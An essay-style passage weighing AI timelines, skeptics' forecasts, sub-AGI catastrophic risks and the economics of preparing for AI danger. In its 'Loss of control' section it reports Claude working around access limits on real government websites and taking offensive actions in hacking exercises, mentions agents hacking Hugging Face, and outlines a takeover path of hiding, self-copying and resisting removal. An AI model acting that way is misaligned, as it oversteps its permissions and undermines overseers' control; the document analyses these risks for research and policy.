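In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that poor learning holds the models back. He says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but "it can't be my video editor", and that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He still expects superintelligence by 2030 because he thinks AI needs to be good at only one narrow job, AI research, to start removing its other weaknesses, though there is still little evidence that it can invent new methods.

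Some people think the argument over deep learning's limits is already over. Latent Space reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI says AGI is here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, says it is "almost" here, by a definition that covers only tasks done on a computer and leaves out most actual jobs.

### Refuted, or proved right?

The systems that passed these tests differ from the LLMs that skeptics doubted in 2021. Developers have since added tools, such as programs that run code or check proofs, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Marcus says his view has always been that scaling would not lead to AGI, "and it hasn't", and he can cite these additions as proof.

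Marcus has some support. Carlini judged in 2025 that GPT-4.5, a much more expensive text predictor than GPT-4, was only slightly better on almost every benchmark. But AGI's absence so far adds little support, because AGI would be absent until the day it arrived whether or not Marcus was right.

Whether the additions refute a skeptic depends on what the skeptic said. Skeptics who said that *text prediction alone* would stall can claim to have been right, but those who said that *neural networks* could not reason their way through new problems can't, because reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters of the same network. Tools are harder to judge, because a proof checker applies explicit logical rules, which is the kind of reasoning Marcus wanted to bring back. But proof checkers have existed for decades without settling a Millennium problem, so the new element was a network that could decide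 what to give them.

Some skeptics want symbols built more deeply into the system. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, told Transformer that an LLM is like a net that always has small holes, however densely woven. He thinks fixed parameters keep LLMs from producing truly new ideas. When asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, his company's platform proposed a lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got a similar design. Scientists had been publishing designs based on butterfly wings for decades, so neither system had necessarily invented anything.

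Even if skeptics are right that text prediction lacked something essential, and reinforcement learning supplied it, that would offer very little reassurance about AI danger. The companies that developed the text predictors would have found the missing part within a few years, and deep learning would be no less likely to reach AGI.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

Patel had argued for a year and a half that the models' inability to learn was a serious obstacle. In an earlier interview with the Limitless Podcast, he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, and early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

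The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts just as abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecast dates had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that before 2029 a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would probably happen in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

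Lifland and colleagues' main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with roughly 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Even under their fastest model, the chance of that had been under 4%, so they, too, had underestimated the technology. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were really anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Because the forecast changed so much in response to one report about one company, later evidence could reverse the change.

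These two changes of mind should not count as independent evidence, because Patel cites the same METR report and thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", for help with his essay.

Ege Erdil, the Google DeepMind researcher whose work with Sevilla on waiting times appeared earlier, still expects full automation much later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), his median date is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that a feedback loop in AI research will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, because he sees too little evidence that better software could drive such a loop without more chips and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

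Erdil's date gives little support to the view that deep learning has reached its limit, because he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and fold laundry with robot hands at roughly human speed. An earlier podcast with him and Tamay Besiroglu was titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, so he may since have moved his date earlier.

### How far the record should move a skeptic

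The skeptic in the worked example gave deep learning a 10% chance of producing the first AGI by 2050. If they had not yet taken any of these results into account, the right change depends on how much more likely the results are if deep learning will succeed than if it won't. A chance of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. If the results are three times as likely when deep learning succeeds, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. With the other assumptions unchanged:

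| How many times likelier the results are if deep learning succeeds | New chance for deep learning | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 18% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 10.3% |
| 10 | 53% | 13.5% |

The largest factors apply to people whose reason for doubt implied a limit that deep learning has since passed. The proofs of 2026 remove most of the case for someone who thought that networks could only repeat what people already knew, but someone who always said that the obstacle was learning on the job has much less to revise. For most skeptics a factor of two or three seems reasonable, which leaves them still doubtful but less reassured about AI danger.

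Applying the factor separately to every broken limit would be a mistake. Four factors of three would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but only if each result were independent evidence. The results in mathematics and on the ARC tests probably both relied heavily on the same advance, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Counting failures is also unfair to skeptics. A prediction that something will *never* happen can be proven false but not true, so the record contains only failures and open cases. It would look bad even if deep learning did have a limit. How long each named limit lasted is more informative, and LeCun's table, Carlini's last barrier and ARC-AGI-3 all lasted less than two years.

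Optimists also have a poor record. Carlini quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, predicting in the 1970s that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025. Progress was somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

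None of this proves that there is no limit. Carlini compares the skeptic's view to doubting that towers can reach the Moon. Builders could exceed every predicted height limit and still never get there. He points out that physical laws explain why towers fail, whereas nobody knows of such a law for LLMs. He still believes something fundamental will stop their exponential growth, but says he has "no earthly idea" what.

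Funding, rather than technology, might limit deep learning. In the space programme's first seven years, NASA's share of the federal budget rose about fortyfold, and a forecaster in the 1960s could reasonably have expected people on Mars. Then the share fell by half, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. The rockets' record of success gave forecasters no reason to expect the cut. If money for AI ran out in the same way, skeptics would be right about the dates despite having been wrong about almost every specific limit, but later funding could still lead to the discovery.

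Carlini advises anyone who believes in a limit to name it now and agree to change their mind if a model crosses it. Learning on the job is the obvious limit to name. The skeptic now gives deep learning a 25% chance of producing the first AGI by 2050. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a model will learn an office job over several weeks, as a new employee does, by 2030 if deep learning is going to produce the first AGI by 2050, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If a model does it, their estimate for deep learning should rise to 47%. If none does, it should fall to about 9%, slightly below where they originally started.

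## Catastrophic risk from AI that falls short of general intelligence

An AI could become extremely good at breaking into computers without ever learning to do an office job. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, Marcus wrote in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* that it probably wasn't AGI, but that this hardly mattered because "AI doesn't need to be AGI to cause harm!"

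He is right about serious harm, but a catastrophe is much worse. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reserve "existential" for disasters from which humanity never recovers. They call disasters "catastrophic" if they affect about a tenth of humanity but allow recovery, and their examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. Neither would count as a catastrophe in the sense used here, which requires extinction or a permanent, near-total loss of human control. A skeptic could therefore expect weaker AI to cause the worst disaster in a century and still set cN, the risk of catastrophe without AGI, very low.

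People who misuse AI supply the abilities it lacks. A hacker can choose the target, notice that a plan has failed and think of another, so the AI only has to be good at the technical steps. An AI that acted against its developers would have to do all of this itself. Doubt about AGI should therefore reassure us much less about misuse than about an AI takeover.

### Cyberattacks

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of them about exploits, into an index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

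Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 organisations that used the model reported 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic's programme for them included up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so much of the rise may have come from more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already checked.

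In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But according to the journalist Tom Quinn, the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

By 13 November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tally gives 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says the share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained stable at about 1.4%. At that rate, the number of exploited flaws would still roughly double, from about 670 to 1,400.

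Other counts of exploited flaws show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that published flaws rose 105% in a year while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose 37%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, a 67% higher monthly rate. None of these figures measures damage, because one exploited flaw might affect a single company or a million computers.

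So far AI seems to have helped defenders more than attackers. In July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that a VulnCheck researcher thought AI was helping research more than exploitation. But publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Google's researchers saw one group exploiting an AI-discovered flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups within a week. Cisco's security unit Talos expects the surge in discovered flaws to level off once AI has worked through old code, which would help defenders in the long run if they install the patches.

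A catastrophic cyberattack would have to do far more damage than the one in Ukraine in December 2015, when hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers and engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand. It would have to disable power, water and food supplies in nearly every country, keep them disabled for months despite repairs, and leave too few survivors to rebuild. Few attackers would want that, since criminals need victims who can pay and governments need a country to govern. An attack that set off a nuclear war would need fewer steps, but nuclear weapons would then cause most of the deaths.

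### Help with biological weapons

A contagious germ spreads by itself, so a small group could do worldwide damage without attacking thousands of targets. This makes biology the more plausible path to catastrophe, if AI helps people with laboratory work.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomized trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. About half had only the internet, while the others also had the leading LLMs with the safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), not a significant difference. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

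With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with LLMs also tended to get further through each task before failing. According to the paper, its results should not be treated as a worst case.

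The models have also improved since then. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the LLMs had often given bad advice. In one core task, only 29 of the 77 people with LLMs used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded, so as many as 41% of those with a workable plan managed the hands-on part. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find that LLMs help more. But this prediction is based on old transcripts, not on a measurement of what novices can do with the new models.

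LLMs already help novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to LLMs raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. It therefore matters how much protection the difficulty of laboratory work provides. Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and several other scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard. The trial is some evidence against this, because most people with a workable plan still failed.

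Tests of the newest models do not settle whether AI short of general intelligence poses a catastrophic risk. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier ones. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) introduces a review of how far such tests fall short of estimating actual danger.

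Even an expert who made a dangerous virus would be far from causing extinction. The 1918 flu killed roughly 3 to 6% of the people then alive. To cause extinction, a pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill almost all of them, despite quarantines and vaccines. Novices are unlikely to manage this with or without a chatbot. A government programme or a group of trained biologists would be more dangerous, and the trial did not test how much AI would help them.

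cN should include only the risk that AI adds. If the chance of a pandemic that causes extinction by 2050 were 0.1% without AI, and AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, AI would add 0.04 percentage points. To add 5 points, AI would have to multiply the chance by about 50. Nothing in the trial suggests an effect that large, but it used models from 2025, and the estimate has to cover AI up to 2050.

### Military use

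Weak AI can be dangerous in a military system because it is weak. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. The system was nowhere near general intelligence, and the danger was that people might have trusted its reports.

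A skeptic who thinks neural networks fail in unfamiliar situations has an extra reason to worry about using them to interpret a nuclear crisis, because such a crisis would be very unfamiliar. If rival armies use AI to react faster, each will have a reason to give its officers less time to check the AI's output. This weakens a reply the skeptic might make, that generals know about such failures too and will keep people in charge.

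Several more things would have to go wrong for such a mistake to cause an existential catastrophe. Governments would have to let AI influence the use of nuclear weapons without an effective human check, the AI would have to make a serious error during a crisis, and the other side would have to retaliate. The war would then have to kill everyone or leave the survivors permanently unable to recover. A large nuclear war could kill billions of people, many of them through famine, and still leave survivors who could eventually recover.

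### Gradual transfer of decisions

Machines could also take over decisions without any accident or attack. Banks, employers, armies and governments might each hand more decisions to specialised systems because these are cheaper or faster. Grey and Segerie warn that people could come to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, even if every system worked as intended.

This loss of control seems unlikely to become near-total without AGI. If the specialised systems could together do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, and learn new work as it arose, they would together amount to AGI. If they couldn't, companies and governments would still need people, who could refuse to cooperate or switch the systems off. That would give people some power but wouldn't guarantee them control, since dictatorships also need workers and often give them little say.

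Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential disaster. Specialised AI could help create one by monitoring everyone and identifying opponents. The rulers would still be human, so the regime would not be a catastrophe as defined here unless they also lost control to the AI. Someone who thinks such a regime should count needs a higher value for cN and has more reason to fear AI that falls short of AGI.

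### Loss of control by weaker systems

Some current models act against restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things it should not have done on real websites, including working around access limits. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the sites. In one case, a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic reported that the real-world impact was minimal.

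Anthropic had investigated more severe incidents in September, which arose from hacking exercises. In one follow-up test, it edited the record of an incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. But Claude kept to the exercise it had been given, did not try to work with other agents and did not hide what it had done. In some cases it tried to stop.

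These incidents are good evidence that an AI without general intelligence can cross boundaries its developers meant it to respect, but much weaker evidence that it could take over. To take over, an AI would need a lasting aim beyond its immediate task. It would have to hide, copy itself to computers its developers could not shut down, and defeat repeated attempts to remove it. Eventually it would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running without human help, or keep enough people working for it. Doing all this would require a very wide range of abilities, so the absence of AGI is more reassuring about a takeover than about any of the other dangers.

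### How large is the risk without AGI?

Any value for cN is a judgement, because there is no record of such catastrophes from which to calculate it. One way to estimate it is to multiply the probability of a large disaster by the probability that such a disaster leads to extinction or a permanent loss of control. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, in a world without AGI, AI contributes to a disaster by 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity. If one in 200 such disasters led to extinction or a permanent loss of control, cN would be 0.1%. If one in 20 did, cN would be 1%, and if one in four did, it would be 5%.

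One in four seems high. Grey and Segerie mention research according to which an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely, and humanity recovered from the Black Death. But nobody designed the Black Death, and an attacker with AI might aim for extinction.

In the worked example from earlier, doubt about deep learning raised the chance that nobody builds AGI by 2050 from 30% to 60%. Here is what the three values of cN do to the total in the three-case formula, with AGI still carrying a 20% risk by either route:

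| Risk of catastrophe without AGI (cN) | Total before the doubt | Total after the doubt | Total for someone certain that AGI won't arrive by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14.0% | 8.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 1% |
| 5% | 15.5% | 11.0% | 5% |

The doubt lowers the total in every row, and would do so as long as cN stayed below 20%, the same as the risk from AGI. For the skeptic who still gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, weaker AI accounts for less than a hundredth of the remaining risk in the top row and more than a quarter in the bottom one. But for someone who is certain that AGI won't arrive, all the risk from AI comes from weaker systems, so their total varies fiftyfold across the rows, and they cannot defend a low estimate just by explaining why LLMs will never be general.

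cN also depends on why the skeptic doubts that deep learning will lead to general AI. If AI stops improving soon, the systems of 2050 will resemble those of 2026, and defenders will have had decades to adapt to them. But if Byrnes is right that LLMs may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others, the AI of 2050 could be far better than any human hacker or virologist without being general. If a skeptic raised cN from 1% to 5% for this reason, the total would fall from 14.3% to 11%, rather than to 8.6%.

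## How small a chance of danger still justifies preparation

Someone certain that nobody will build AGI by 2050 might still put the risk of catastrophe from weaker AI at 0.1%. Few people would worry about a risk that small, but reducing it could still be worth the money. Many people who work on AI danger argue from asymmetric stakes, the claim that failing to prepare for a real danger is far worse than preparing for one that never comes. If that claim is true, a skeptic could be right about deep learning and still have to support some preparation.

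### Chappell's premises and Bengio's demand

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell makes the case in *The basic argument for AI safety*, subtitled *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*. Its premises, slightly shortened, are:

1. Humanity will develop superintelligence sooner or later. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away, and reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of it within five years.
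2. The stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it.
3. Even if AI improves without sudden jumps, people could gradually lose power to it.
4. People should not neglect credible near-term risks of disempowerment or extinction. A 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to make the risk credible.

Chappell concludes that AI danger warrants urgent research and precautions, but leaves open which precautions.

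Doubt about deep learning is mainly a reason to doubt the dates in the first premise, but the argument requires only a small chance that those dates are right. One commenter quoted Ada Lovelace, who warned in 1843 against exaggerated ideas of what Babbage's proposed computer could do. Chappell replied that Lovelace could have been about 99% sure that progress would soon hit a hurdle and still have taken the other 1% seriously.

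The 1% in the fourth premise is the chance of building a dangerous technology. If that technology had a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be only 0.2%. Chappell doesn't say what the precautions would cost, so we can't tell from the argument whether any particular precaution is worthwhile.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Yoshua Bengio asks for "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about", because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI behave as its developers intend. To those who think AGI is decades away, he replies that some addition to current methods might be enough to reach it, and that laws and treaties can also take decades. How strong the evidence has to be depends on how burdensome the precautions are and how well they work.

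### A threshold for preparing

Let p be the probability of the danger, L the loss if it happens, r the share of the danger that a preparation removes, and K what the preparation costs. Without the preparation, the expected loss is p·L. With it, the expected loss is p·(1 − r)·L. The difference is what the preparation is worth, so it passes the test if

p·r·L > K

Suppose a $10 billion programme would remove 1% of a 1% risk to 8 billion lives. It would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. If the risk were only 1 in 100,000, the same programme would save 800 lives on average, at $12.5 million each.

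US regulators would still consider that a reasonable price. They estimate how much people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to save one life on average. That $14.2 million is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for changes in prices and incomes.

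At $14.2 million per life, the programme is worth its cost if the risk is above about 1 in 114,000. The US government might count only the 330 million or so people who live in the United States, and the threshold also depends on r:

| Share of the risk that $10 billion removes (r) | Lowest risk that justifies it, counting 8 billion lives | Lowest risk that justifies it, counting only American lives |
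|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 114,000 | 1 in 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 11,400 | 1 in 470 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1,140 | 1 in 47 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 114 | 1 in 4.7 |

The thresholds in the first column favor preparation, because they are based on valuing every life in the world at what Americans will pay to save one. At $1 million per life, the threshold in the top row would rise to 1 in 8,000.

The 8.6% total risk for the skeptic in the worked example exceeds every threshold in the table except the last one for American lives. A skeptic who thinks AGI carries a 20% risk would need to put the chance of it arriving before the deadline below 1 in 22,700, and consider weaker AI almost perfectly safe, to bring the total below 1 in 114,000 through doubt alone. Few people can be that confident in a forecast about technology. A 1% chance that the skeptic's whole outlook is wrong and the original 14.3% was right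 would by itself contribute a risk of about 1 in 700.

The threshold also shows how much evidence it would take to meet Bengio's demand. To lower the chance of danger from 8.6% to 1 in 114,000, the skeptic would need evidence more than 10,000 times as likely if the danger is not real as if it is. By comparison, AI's results so far have shifted the odds on deep learning by a factor of perhaps two or three.

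A skeptic can more easily reject the programme by arguing that r is tiny. One of Chappell's commenters did this, saying that researchers cannot study a technology that does not exist, so even a 1% chance of superintelligence within a decade would not justify the work. Whether preparation works is a separate question from how likely the danger is, but it matters just as much to the result.

### What governments and donors might pay

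In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the chance of a disaster that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 181,500 American lives on average. Even when they assume a low value of $7 million per life and steeply discount later benefits, they estimate that the reduction is worth $646 billion.

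Shulman and Thornley base the 0.1-point figure on judgment rather than measurement. They ask readers to imagine 1,000 versions of the world that fit everything known about this one, and judge that the package would prevent a disaster in at least one of them. AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost, so a skeptic about AI could support almost everything else in the package. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. To justify the spending, someone who put the decade's risk from AI at 0.1% would have to believe that $10 billion could remove about 1.5% of that risk.

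If future lives are discounted, doubt about deep learning also weakens the case for preparing by moving the expected danger further away. At 7% a year, the highest rate considered, a life saved in 2060 counts for a tenth as much as a life saved in 2026. A skeptic who expects AGI in 2060 would therefore need about ten times the probability of catastrophe to justify the same spending today. At 3% a year, the factor is less than three. Many philosophers reject any such discount on lives, since a death in 2060 is no less bad for the person who dies.

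Two economic models suggest much larger budgets, but neither shows that the available preparations are worth that much. Growiec and Prettner calculate that a government would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the estimate they attribute to LeCun. This figure is for removing the risk completely (an r of 100%), and it assumes that safe AI would make everyone enormously richer.

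*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Its main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction from AI over ten years. It also assumes that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP each year. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%.

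Those recommendations look too high given the paper's own numbers. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes two-thirds of the removable risk, but Jones values removing all of that risk at only 60% of one year's GDP. The model appears to compare the benefit of ten years' spending with the cost of one year's. If it included the cost of all ten years, the best budget in the main example would be zero, and the risk would have to be roughly 3% before any spending was worthwhile.

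The corrected threshold is far above 1 in 114,000, mostly because Jones assumes that money achieves much less and partly because the paper counts only American lives. The first $10 billion would remove only about 0.01% of the risk, compared with 1% in the earlier example. If Jones is right about how little money can do, skepticism about deep learning that lowers someone's estimate of the danger from 5% to 1% could determine whether they should consider preparation justified.

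A programme can pass the test without being the best use of the money. Charities that hand out mosquito nets save a life for roughly $5,000. With an r of 1%, the $10 billion programme beats nets only if the risk is above 2.5%. For the skeptic in the worked example, doubt about deep learning raises the programme's cost per life saved from about $870 to $1,450, which is still cheaper than nets. A donor who puts the risk at 1% should buy nets instead, unless they know of a more effective preparation or also care about the people who would never be born.

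### Paying to keep a choice open

The threshold assumes that people decide once, but they can often start something, learn more and then stop. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, studied choices of this kind. A government that protects an ancient forest can still let a company clear it after learning that it contains nothing special, but nobody can restore a cleared forest that turns out to have contained a valuable plant. Protecting the forest for now therefore has value beyond the forest's expected worth. Economists call this extra value option value, or "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older idea with the same name.

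Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation. Call the results of the two choices A and B, both uncertain today. Someone who decides now gets the larger of the two averages. Someone who decides after learning the results gets the average of whichever turns out larger. The option value is the difference:

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

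Here E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference is never negative, because people who have learned more can still make the choice they would have made without learning it. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain benefits with their averages and so left this value out.

An invented example shows how this lowers the threshold for preparing. Preparation has two stages, costing $1 billion now and $4 billion in ten years. By then people will know whether the danger is real, which today has a 10% chance. If it is real, completed preparations avoid losses of $30 billion, but nobody can complete them without starting now. Committing to both stages today costs $5 billion for an average benefit of $3 billion, so a single yes-or-no decision would reject it. Paying for the first stage and continuing only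 if the danger is real has an average value of $1.6 billion:

0.1 × (30 − 4) − 1 = 1.6

Starting to prepare is justified if the chance of danger is about 4%, but committing to everything requires a chance of almost 17%. A skeptic therefore has good reason to support small early projects while opposing a huge programme.

A skeptic can use the same theory to argue for waiting, since money spent is also hard to recover. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes this point about climate change, where both the cost of cutting emissions and the warming may be irreversible. If people in the example could start in ten years and still finish in time, waiting would be worth $2.5 billion, more than starting now. So option value favours starting early only if the decisive information would arrive too late for people to prepare. Byrnes expects it to arrive too late, while George expects a long series of useful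 warnings.

The information also has to be about the danger. A skeptic who heard that LLMs had stalled would learn little about whether another architecture was five years away. Someone who waited for researchers to settle the argument over deep learning could learn the answer and still not know whether to prepare.

Developing AI can sometimes teach people more than waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model, people learn about a technology both by waiting and by building it. Restraint now preserves the option of halting later, but the paper concludes that the 2023 call to pause large AI experiments was premature, because further scaling had taught people a great deal without significant harm. The paper came out a month before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another economic model, finds that pausing early to learn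 protects more of the later development, but that stronger models can make safety research more productive and that early knowledge may lose its value as AI changes.

### Pascal's mugging

Critics often compare worry about AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should live as though God exists because they would gain heaven if they were right and lose only a little if they were wrong. A closer comparison is Pascal's mugging, a finite version that *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) traces to Yudkowsky in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009. In that paper's example, an AGI cares only about paper clips. A stranger claims to control an infinite universe and threatens to eradicate all the paper clips in it unless the AGI gives him some resources. The AGI complies even if it sees only a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth.

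The inequality p·r·L > K can be exploited in the same way, because a large enough L can make up for any p. L becomes enormous if it includes everyone who might ever live, and then no skeptic could be confident enough to bring p·r·L below K. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) quotes Bostrom's calculation that, even if an estimate of 10⁵² future lives had only a 1% chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth far more than a billion lives.

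Counting only people alive now removes most of the problem. L is then 8 billion lives, and someone who puts the risk at one in a billion can refuse to pay. Shulman and Thornley recommend this approach for governments. They point out that a policy based on the value of all future generations would require extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject it.

Another response is to ignore tiny probabilities. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this in 2019 and suggested a cutoff of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the next day. *Exceeding Expectations* offers a more flexible rule, under which a rational person must reject an option only if another is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome and more likely to reach some levels. Under this rule,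 a rational person need not always choose a small chance of an astronomical reward, even when its average value is larger.

A skeptic could dismiss a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophe under Buffon's cutoff but not under Monton's. Any cutoff also has trouble with risks that can be divided into smaller ones. The chance of dying on one short drive is below one in a million, so a driver who applied Buffon's cutoff would leave the seat belt off. An American who did this on every drive would be neglecting a lifetime risk of about 1%.

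A stronger version of the mugging objection, which concerns the chance that a preparation makes a difference, has the same problem. With a risk of 1% and an r of 1%, the $10 billion has only a 1-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a single donor's $10,000 share has a chance of about one in ten billion. But if that small chance justified one donor in refusing, it would justify all of them, and together they would fail to save 800,000 lives on average.

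Bengio answers the comparison with Pascal more directly by denying that the probability is tiny. He cites a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) likewise argues that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are so high. Both are good replies to a critic who accepts those probabilities. But a skeptic who estimates the chance at one in a million has to decide how much the researchers' opinions should raise that estimate, and such surveys have serious weaknesses.

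One of Chappell's commenters asked why the number of believers should matter. About 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, and the stakes there are also very large, but few Western philosophers think they must therefore give it a 1% chance of being true. Another replied that AGI would break no known law of physics and that some of the world's largest companies are trying to build it.

*Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) proposes three safeguards against Pascal's muggings. Before acting on an unlikely disaster, people should be confident in a lower limit for its probability, be confident in an upper limit for its impact, and look for other hypotheses that deserve as much attention. The first condition is easier to meet for AI than for the paper-clip threat, because the formula for catastrophe breaks its probability into steps that people can debate. The third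 is harder to meet, because some of the other hypotheses concern whether the preparations themselves could do harm.

Byrnes thinks many skeptics refuse to prepare for AI danger because there is a slight chance that it won't arrive, which he called an "insane bizarro-world reversal of Pascal’s wager". He was answering someone who said there was "no guarantee" that AI would not stall for 30 years. Byrnes agreed that there was no guarantee, but compared this reasoning to putting a space heater beside the curtains because nobody can guarantee that the house will burn down. He also thought that someone who gave AGI even odds of arriving within 30 years should not call themselves a skeptic of the risk, any more than someone who gave even odds of an alien invasion should.

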